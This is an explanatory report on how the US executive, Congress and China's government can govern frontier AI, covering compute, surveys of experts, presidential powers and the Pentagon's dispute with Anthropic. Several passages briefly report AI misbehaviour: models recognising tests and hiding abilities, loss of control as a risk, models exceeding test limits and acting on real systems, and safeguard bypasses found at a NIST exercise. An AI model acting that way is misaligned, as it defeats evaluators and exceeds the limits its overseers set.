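# How the US Executive Branch, the US Congress and the Chinese Government Shape Frontier AI and Global Catastrophic Risk

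## What are frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and where can a state act?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or operating a computer, whereas most earlier AI programs did one job each. Many researchers think that frontier AI could cause or worsen a global disaster. There is dispute over how likely that is and how far governments could prevent it. Much of the debate concerns three institutions: the US presidency and the agencies under it, the US Congress, and the Chinese government under the Communist Party. The leading developers are subject to American or Chinese law, and both states also have nuclear weapons and large biological research programmes, which are older sources of global danger.

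### Models, weights and compute

An AI model learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that today's models consist of layers of connected units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce the model's mistakes. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a thief who copies the weights gets most of what the developer paid for.

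Many developers keep their weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can watch for abuse and cut off a user. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. That helps researchers and small firms with little money, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the weights after release and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. In September 2026, two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, led the ranking of open-weight models by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

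Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run a model. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A single chip doing 10^15 operations a second would need nearly 16,000 years to do that many, while 100,000 such chips running without pause would need about 58 days.

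Lawmakers like this number because a company can estimate it before training starts. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier developers, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as the technology advances. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers now also gain capability by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which California's count leaves out. A government can base the threshold on capability instead, but then it must wait until there is a model to test.

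### Catastrophic and existential risk

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm to people across much of the world. The term has no sharp lower limit. The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who in 2008 counted an event with 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe and one with 10,000 deaths as too small. California's legislators use a far lower threshold for "catastrophic risk", which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A risk that a company reports as catastrophic under Californian law may therefore be far too small to count as a global catastrophic risk.

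Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a disaster from which civilisation never recovers. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 3–6% of the world's population, according to an encyclopedia text hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university. It was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because societies rebuilt and populations grew again.

When Congress wrote both terms into federal law in 2022, it defined existential risk as the risk of human extinction alone. Researchers usually define it more broadly. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) also includes catastrophes of similar magnitude, such as a permanent global collapse or a long-lasting global dictatorship. The broader definition matters for AI because some outcomes that worry researchers would leave most people alive.

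### Four routes from AI to catastrophe

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes four ways advanced AI could lead to disaster. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI worldwide.

- **Misuse.** Someone uses a model to make a biological weapon or to attack the computers that run essential services. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, though it is hard to know how much the need for materials still holds such people back.
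- **Loss of control.** People can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Barnett and Scher expect this by default if companies soon build AI that far surpasses humans; Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas.
- **War between great powers.** A state that fears a rival's AI will give it a decisive military advantage may sabotage or attack the rival's projects, and the conflict may escalate.
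- **Seizure of power.** A small group that controls advanced AI uses it to take over a state, or several, and makes its rule permanent.

The same state action can reduce one of these risks and increase another. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as high if governments leave development to private firms, and as low if the US government runs a national project, because fewer people would have access to the models. But they rate the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as higher under the national project. These ratings are their own judgements, and someone less worried about a race between states could reasonably rate the risks differently.

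### From chip to user

Pre-training, the longest and most compute-intensive stage of building a frontier model, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A government can subsidise the factories that make these chips, buy chips for its own use, or forbid sales to particular customers. It can also impose export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. Restrictions on sales work only while buyers lack a substitute. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model, released in June 2026, entirely on Chinese chips.

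The chips go into data centres, which need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. A state has the same powers over these as over any large industrial site. It can grant or refuse permits and grid connections, lend money, send inspectors and, in an emergency, cut the power or take the building over. It can also build a centre itself, and California has set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. Large sites are also hard to hide. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's research, Ben Cottier estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

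Companies rent computing capacity to one another, so the location of chips does not show who uses them. Epoch AI publishes estimates of chip use separately from its figures on sales and ownership (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers have rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on such rentals (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

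Developers first collect and clean data, then pre-train the model for weeks or months, and finally refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers. A state could fund this work, require a licence for any run above a set number of FLOP, inspect how well a company guards its weights, forbid a run, or seize the weights. Pre-training is the easiest stage to police because it uses so much hardware in one operation. It has become harder to police because developers have learned to spread a training run over several sites and can use distillation, in which a new model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation needs no access to the stronger model's weights, so guarding the weights does not prevent it.

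Before release, developers test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Governments can contribute secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), President Donald Trump told agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. He also told them to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Trump specified that the order authorised no mandatory licence. Another government could require models to pass a test before release, but a pass would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous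 ability may stay hidden until after release.

Release is the last point at which a state can stop an open-weight model from spreading. If a model stays on the developer's servers, officials can still order the company to withdraw it, limit who may use it or add safeguards after release. California law requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Rules about release don't cover models that a company runs only for its own staff. California partly covers this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

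Once people are using a model, the state can buy access for its own agencies and, if it is a large buyer, attach conditions to the contract. It can prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, as Trump told the attorney general to do in the June order. It can require developers to report accidents; California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It can also protect likely targets, for example by helping the owners of hospitals and banks repair flaws in their software. The state can do little else about an open-weight model already in circulation.

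### Where the leading developers are

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in late 2026. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) noted that their models essentially filled the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index, and that the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth. The American companies xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models.

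China has many more contenders. Gul mentions dozens, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University researchers counted 50 major models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. Newer American models have since made the headline outdated.

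The US and Chinese governments therefore have direct jurisdiction over nearly all the leading developers. Each can summon executives, search offices and enforce an order at home without another state's consent. Washington can reach most of the frontier through three companies, while Beijing would have to bind a large and changing group of developers, where a newcomer can release a strong model with little warning. Neither government's courts can reach everyone abroad who has downloaded an open-weight model.

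### The three institutions

The president heads the executive branch, which carries out federal law through departments and agencies. Several of them deal with frontier AI. In the June order, Trump assigned work to the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense, which includes the National Security Agency, an electronic intelligence service. Homeland Security has a cybersecurity agency that protects civilian networks. The Commerce Department also deals with frontier AI. It administers the export controls on chips and contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement and standards body.

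Congress makes federal law and has two chambers, the Senate, to which each state elects two members, and the House of Representatives, where seats are allocated by population. Committees in each chamber do most of the detailed work. Measures on small subjects can become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law to which members often attach other measures. Congress passed the 2022 definitions of catastrophic and existential risk this way. In the same act, Congress required the homeland security secretary to report on global catastrophic risk every ten years to four committees, two in each chamber.

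In China the Communist Party rules without electoral competition, and the ministries, the legislature and the courts work under its leadership. The term "party-state" refers to the Party and the government bodies it directs. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a decision began in a Party body or in the ministry that announced it. Local governments and public universities such as Tsinghua also belong to the party-state, so it is tied to AI developers through research and funding as well as regulation.

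## Which experts named these governments, and what were they asked?

When the Effective Institutions Project asked experts which institutions were most powerful, they named the US presidency, Congress and the Chinese party-state. This is one reason to study all three together. The project is a working group that looks for ways to improve how important organisations make decisions. The survey was an early step in its analysis, published in 2022, of where such improvements would do the most good.

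### The 2022 survey

Ian David Moss, who directed the analysis, and his team sent a short questionnaire to 92 people they had chosen, and 30 replied. The 92 included scholars of institutions, retired politicians and diplomats, heads of foundations and charities, senior consultants and journalists. The team asked each person to name at least five institutions "among the most powerful or influential in the world" and explain their choices. They could name companies, charities and media groups as well as government bodies.

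More than a third of the 30 experts, so at least 11, named the US presidency or executive branch. The same was true of Congress, the Chinese Communist Party or government, and Meta. At least five experts named each of Alphabet (Google's parent company), the Gates Foundation, the United Nations in general, and the UN Security Council. The experts wrote in the names themselves, so someone who left out Congress may still have thought it powerful.

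Twenty-five respondents let the Effective Institutions Project publish their names. They included Washington Post national security reporter Dana Priest, former Afghan ambassador to the United States Roya Rahmani, and Czech deputy minister Marek Havrda. Several worked in global health, economic development or philanthropy. A few studied existential risk, including Carl Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Moss estimated that about a third of the 30 had some connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, or to longtermism, the view that today's choices should give heavy weight to effects on the far future. He had expected this group to answer differently from the others, but both groups mostly picked the same institutions.

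The question didn't mention AI or existential risk, so a respondent could name Congress just because it controls the US budget, or the Chinese government just because it rules 1.4 billion people. The replies are therefore evidence that respondents considered these institutions powerful in general. They also date from an earlier period in AI, when OpenAI had around 250 employees.

### The model of 41 institutions

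The link to existential risk came from a separate calculation. Moss's team first listed 1,207 large or prominent organisations and looked at who had sat on 55 global commissions between 2016 and 2021. They then shortlisted every institution that had two nominations in the survey or links to four or more of the commissions, and added a few others, for a total of 77.

Volunteers wrote three-to-five-page profiles of 41 of the 77 institutions. For 24 of them, the writer had no special knowledge of the institution and relied on desk research. For the other 17, the writer knew the subject, an outside expert had checked the text, or both. No profile received the team's highest grade, which required several outside reviewers.

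The team then built a spreadsheet with more than 1,700 variables. For each institution, they imagined a well-designed $100 million effort to improve its decisions. They estimated how much it would increase human wellbeing over ten years, measured in life-years adjusted for quality of life, and how much it would reduce existential risk over a century. They lowered the estimates for institutions that seemed hard to influence and for improvements that would probably happen anyway. They didn't specify what the reform would be. The Effective Institutions Project had recommended this generic approach in the 2021 framework behind the model, for comparing many institutions when the user doesn't know all of them well.

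The team estimated the total risk at about 8% over the next century, after reviewing a database of published estimates that the researcher Michael Aird had compiled. They calculated that improvements at all 41 institutions could remove up to 1.2 percentage points, or 15%, of this risk. Ten institutions accounted for over 70% of the removable risk, or at least 0.84 points.

In the comments under the Effective Institutions Project's analysis, a reader worked through how the team reached such a figure for the president's office. As the reader understood the spreadsheet, a successful effort would halve the existential risk that ran through the office, but 40% of that reduction would have happened anyway. The remaining 60% would lower total risk by 0.135 percentage points. These numbers imply that the team assigned the office about 0.45 of the 8 points, since 0.135 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45. Moss corrected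 the reader's figure for the cost and did not dispute the rest. Each input was a team member's judgement rather than a measurement.

### How the rankings differ from the nominations

The survey respondents mostly named whole governments, but the team modelled particular bodies within them. Congress and China's cabinet each appeared in only one of the two top-ten lists.

| Body | Survey of experts | Wellbeing over 10 years | Existential risk over 100 years |
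|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Office of the President | More than a third named the presidency or executive branch | Top ten | Top ten |
| US National Security Council | Belongs to the executive branch | Top ten | Top ten |
| US Congress | More than a third named it | Outside the top ten | Top ten |
| Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party | More than a third named the Party or government | Top ten | Top ten |
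| State Council of China | Belongs to the Chinese government | Top ten | Outside the top ten |

Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and DeepMind were also in both top tens. The remaining two places went to Google and the World Health Organization on the ten-year list, and to Alphabet and the European Union on the century list.

The president commands the armed forces, issues executive orders, nominates judges and the heads of agencies, and can invoke emergency powers. Moss's team also thought the president's office unusually easy to redirect, because each new president chooses the agenda and the closest advisers. The National Security Council, which is part of that office, brings the president together with the departments responsible for defence, diplomacy and intelligence. Its staff numbers in the low hundreds. The team thought the council could soon take on AI risk because it is small and close to the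 president, and that its planning in quiet years could help in a crisis.

The Politburo is the leading group of Chinese Communist Party officials, and its seven-member Standing Committee includes the Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping. It sets high-level policy and decides promotions throughout the institutions the Party and state control. In some fields it has few staff and takes advice from Chinese think tanks and academics. The Effective Institutions Project considered this a very narrow route to influence, and thought people and organisations inside China were better placed to use it.

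The State Council is China's cabinet. Moss's team called it the country's chief regulator of AI and ranked it highly over ten years mainly because it steers the economy. They expected it to do little more than carry out the Politburo's orders in a war between great powers or an AI emergency, the situations that matter most for existential risk. The profile contains at least one error, describing Li Keqiang, then China's premier, as vice premier.

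Congress sets the federal budget, confirms senior appointments and can change almost any law, but the team noted that procedural hurdles and party conflict often kept it from funding the government for more than a few months at a time. They still thought progress on existential risk was possible, because the subject divided the parties less than most others, and suggested that members form a caucus for future generations.

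### How much weight the result can bear

The 1.2 points are a poor guide to how much safer these governments could make the world. Moss's team asked readers not to take the numbers literally and described them as something like an upper bound, since any real campaign would achieve only part of the possible gain. They also acknowledged that they had not counted the harm a badly run campaign might do. They cared more about ranking the institutions correctly than about the size of any estimate. The whole exercise took 250 to 300 hours of work and had a grant of about $25,000.

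The survey's 30 respondents are too few to represent any wider group of experts. The team chose whom to invite, and two-thirds of those invited did not reply. At least 13 of the 25 named respondents also suggested other people to contact, so the sample partly followed professional networks. None of the 25 gave a Chinese affiliation. The exact shares therefore mean little. Agreement across fields is somewhat more informative, though most well-read people would call the US and Chinese governments powerful anyway.

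The team asked respondents only about power. Donors and campaigners also need to know how easily an institution can be influenced, because a very powerful one may be almost impossible to change. One commenter pointed out that the claim about ten institutions was partly circular, because the model covered only institutions already considered powerful, so smaller bodies that were easier to change could not appear. Moss replied that the model did count large, bureaucratic organisations as harder to influence, and that he would be surprised if the top ten's share fell below 55% with all 77 institutions included. But he also called the claim a working hypothesis and said his confidence in it was moderately low. He mentioned sharing seven LinkedIn contacts with the president's chief of staff to show that the White House was less remote than critics supposed, but this is weak evidence that anyone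 could change what a president does.

The team had counted it as an advantage that a president can easily reorganise the office. Another commenter replied that the next administration can undo a reform just as easily. This weakens a model that tries to look a century ahead.

AI had a large effect on the century ranking because the estimates of AI risk in Aird's database were generally much higher than those for other dangers, so organisations involved in AI ranked highest. Moss's team acknowledged that their results would be skewed if the database contained too many pessimists. Such a skew would probably affect the rankings of the presidency and the Politburo less than OpenAI's, since both also ranked highly in the team's lower-bound estimates. The ten-year ranking is not a fully independent check, because its scores also included how institutions would handle extreme events.

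Some readers objected to the whole approach. One asked what use there was in a category that contained both Amazon and Congress. Moss answered that both were institutions under the Effective Institutions Project's 2021 framework, which defined an institution as a formally organised group of people, usually with some kind of legal identity. He agreed that each would need its own strategy. Another reader did not want to rely on calculations the team had kept private, and Moss then released the spreadsheet. He admitted that he had once considered dropping the model and publishing only the survey.

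The list also shows how quickly such judgements go out of date. When a reader asked about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Moss called its absence from the survey an oversight, but FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Anthropic, now one of the three leading developers, appears in the analysis only as a new company started by former OpenAI researchers.

Moss's team planned a second, more rigorous round for the winter of 2022–23 but does not appear to have published it. In late 2022 the Effective Institutions Project launched a grant fund that still gave priority to the institutions on the first list. Metaculus' *Effective Institutions Project* (2023) contains forecasting questions about institutions the group had already identified, but no new ranking. The group later moved most of its resources into AI governance, according to Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI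 governance*.

### Surveys from 2026

Two newer surveys asked about AI directly, although neither asked people to name the most powerful institutions. The first came from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, which collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. CFR recruited by email among its own members and partner institutes abroad (Brandt and Segal, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*). Only 237 people answered every section. Of those who gave personal details, 84% were in North America and 41% were 65 or older. More of them rated themselves familiar with or expert in international relations (73%) than the technical side of AI (39%).

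More than 80% of respondents expected international AI governance in 2035 to fall in the lower half of a scale from fragmented to coherent, where full coherence meant that all major countries followed common, enforced rules. They were more divided over how many developers would be able to build frontier AI, with about 46% leaning towards two or three and 54% towards dozens. Brandt and Segal found that 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected two or three, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 and over, so a younger panel might have favoured the smaller number.

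In CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* questionnaire, the council also asked which actor would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework on AI if one emerged by 2035. More respondents chose a US–China agreement than the European Union, a UN-led process or any other option. This supports the 2022 respondents' choice of countries, but the question assumed that a framework would emerge, so the answers are not a forecast that Washington and Beijing will agree. The questionnaire also treated the United States as a single actor, so the answers don't distinguish the president's role from that of Congress.

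Only 5% of respondents expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions "in different countries" to keep pace with AI by 2035, which does not measure their view of the US or Chinese government today. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, also report that almost 70% thought AI laboratories would be the most powerful non-state actors. The alternatives were armed groups, criminal networks and campaigning organisations, so the figure does not rank laboratories above governments. The view that companies matter more has better support in another result: 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states.

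For the second survey, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, questioned 111 national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 47% had worked in the defence department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 17% in or for Congress. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the survey. Because 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, their views may differ from those of officials in general.

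Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, according to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreports the median as 33% of respondents expecting this outcome. A median of 33% means that about half the panel gave a probability of 33% or more.

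The institute defined an AI-caused catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people, the same number that Bostrom and Ćirković had counted as a global catastrophe. Forty per cent of respondents put the chance of one by 2050 at 5% or more, and a quarter put it at 10% or more. The institute also asked how much of this risk was acceptable, and 61% of those who answered both questions rated the actual risk at or above their own limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also found that 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The survey closed shortly before OpenAI and others disclosed a series of incidents in which frontier models went beyond the limits of their tests and acted on real systems.

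Smaller groups answered questions in their own fields. Of 42 cybersecurity specialists, 48% thought that regaining control of an AI agent that had exceeded its limits would depend entirely on how its operators had set it up, and none was highly confident that control could be regained. Half of the 42 people who answered the nuclear questions were concerned about putting AI into the systems that commanders use to control nuclear weapons. Among 25 specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, 70% thought AI already made biological weapons development meaningfully more likely or would within three years, though each person's answer in a group that small changes the result by four percentage points.

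The experts surveyed in 2022 had named the US government because of its power. In written comments, respondents to this survey doubted that it had the skills to use that power well on AI. The Institute for Security and Technology quotes one respondent on the "lack of technical expertise among senior officials". Another wrote that policymakers depended on what the industry told them and had "no independent capacity for evaluation".

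## What can a US president do without a new law?

A president can direct federal agencies within their legal powers, but an executive order binds a private company only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gives the president that power. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman told his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the leading case on the question, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not, because Congress had not authorised the seizure and his role as commander in chief did not cover it. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's guide from that case, which says that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

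Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, is a recent example of an order that binds only agencies. It tells them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order puts no duties on private parties, and only Congress can change the definition of AI in federal law. Trump later posted that the White House regarded anyone who used the old term as "the enemy", but he named no penalty.

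### Powers to compel companies

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could direct industry in wartime. When national defence requires it, the president can use the Act to make companies fill government orders before other customers' orders, and to allocate scarce materials. Officials can also demand information about industries that defence depends on.

President Joe Biden used that last power in his October 2023 order on AI. He required developers to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, he set the threshold at 10^23. Critics objected that Congress had meant the power for surveys of defence suppliers, not continuous supervision of a new technology.

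It is much less clear that the Act would let a president forbid a company to train or release a model. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden used the act in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The resulting Treasury rules took effect in January 2025 and barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations.

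In February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The ruling left in place the powers to freeze assets and block transactions, which matter more for AI. But those powers require a foreign interest, so they are hard to apply to an American company's domestic training run. The Act also exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped Trump from banning the Chinese-owned app TikTok, and the publisher of an open-weight model could try the same argument.

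Congress wrote neither act with dangerous AI systems in mind. A president who wanted to shut one down could also try to use the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the government to close or take over wire communication facilities during a war or a threat of war. No president has used this power on the internet, and a court might rule that it does not cover a data centre.

### Purchasing, testing, secrecy and requests

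The government can choose what it buys and on what terms, within the procurement laws Congress has passed. This gives a president influence over companies that an executive order cannot reach directly. National Law Review describes federal contracting as a way to turn policy into enforceable obligations, which often spread to the wider market.

Trump used purchasing this way in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he issued on 5 June. He told defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier could disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military relied on without the government's knowledge and approval. He also told them to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that had repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A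 company can avoid these requirements by not selling to these agencies, but it would lose a large customer.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Biden's administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. By May 2026, National Law Review reports, CAISI had begun making agreements for unclassified tests related to cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons. Under these agreements, CAISI can warn a developer about a problem but cannot stop a release.

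Tests run by the executive branch are also open to political pressure. At a NIST exercise in October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the resulting report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

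Presidents also control most of the classification system through executive orders. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, but they generally cannot classify a private laboratory's discovery just because it is dangerous. Congress has made exceptions for nuclear weapons design and for patent applications, which officials can order inventors to keep secret. According to Mondaq, Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing uses classified thresholds for cyber capability to determine which models the scheme covers, so outsiders cannot judge whether officials have set the thresholds well.

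Finally, a president can ask companies to act, which needs no statute as long as they remain free to refuse. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to Biden's White House in 2023, and six technology companies signed a new set with Trump on 29 September 2026, covering controls and audits for frontier models. Arnold & Porter warn that such promises can, over time, shape expectations of reasonable conduct even for companies that did not sign. The government's requests are hard to ignore because it is an important customer and issues export licences. But the Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use threats to suppress speech.

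### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms. The department started using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, and that September it insisted on having them for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those against using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

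Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the last two limits. In a February 2026 statement, he said the department had threatened to force their removal under the Defense Production Act and to declare the company a supply chain risk. He pointed out that the department was treating Claude as both essential to national security and a danger.

In a social media post on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then posted an instruction to label the company a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security". The lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that neither man had cited any legal authority.

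In March, the department invoked two procurement statutes as its authority. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts (Mayer Brown, *Anthropic supply chain risk designation takes effect*, 2026), so Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington. In its brief to the Washington court, Anthropic (2026) noted that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March, finding evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press. She called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August she ruled the designation unlawful. She wrote that the government had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing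 that the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that on 8 April the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the other designation while it heard the case, although it thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

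The judges disagreed about what conduct makes a supplier a risk. The statute covers someone who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, which would include a developer that openly builds limits into its product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it refused work the department considered authorised. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

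Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while other agencies can still buy it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.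 If the ruling survives, the Pentagon will be able to penalise any supplier that limits how its model can be used, provided it can show that the limits might interfere with military work.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA) took a gentler approach when AI models began to find weaknesses in encryption. Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets with mathematical problems that are meant to be too hard for an attacker to solve. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been going on since the summer and that the administration asked the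 companies to pause the work, which some intelligence officials feared China would steal.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In a press release quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used methods. The NSA and two other federal offices added that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

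After The New York Times reported the request to pause, OpenAI and Anthropic responded in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect NIST's approved post-quantum standards. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and would not publish their methods. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule.

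The companies announced no pause. They defended such testing as good practice and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that this appeared to confirm the tests were continuing. A day later, VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The public evidence fits either a refusal or a partial pause that the companies chose not to mention.

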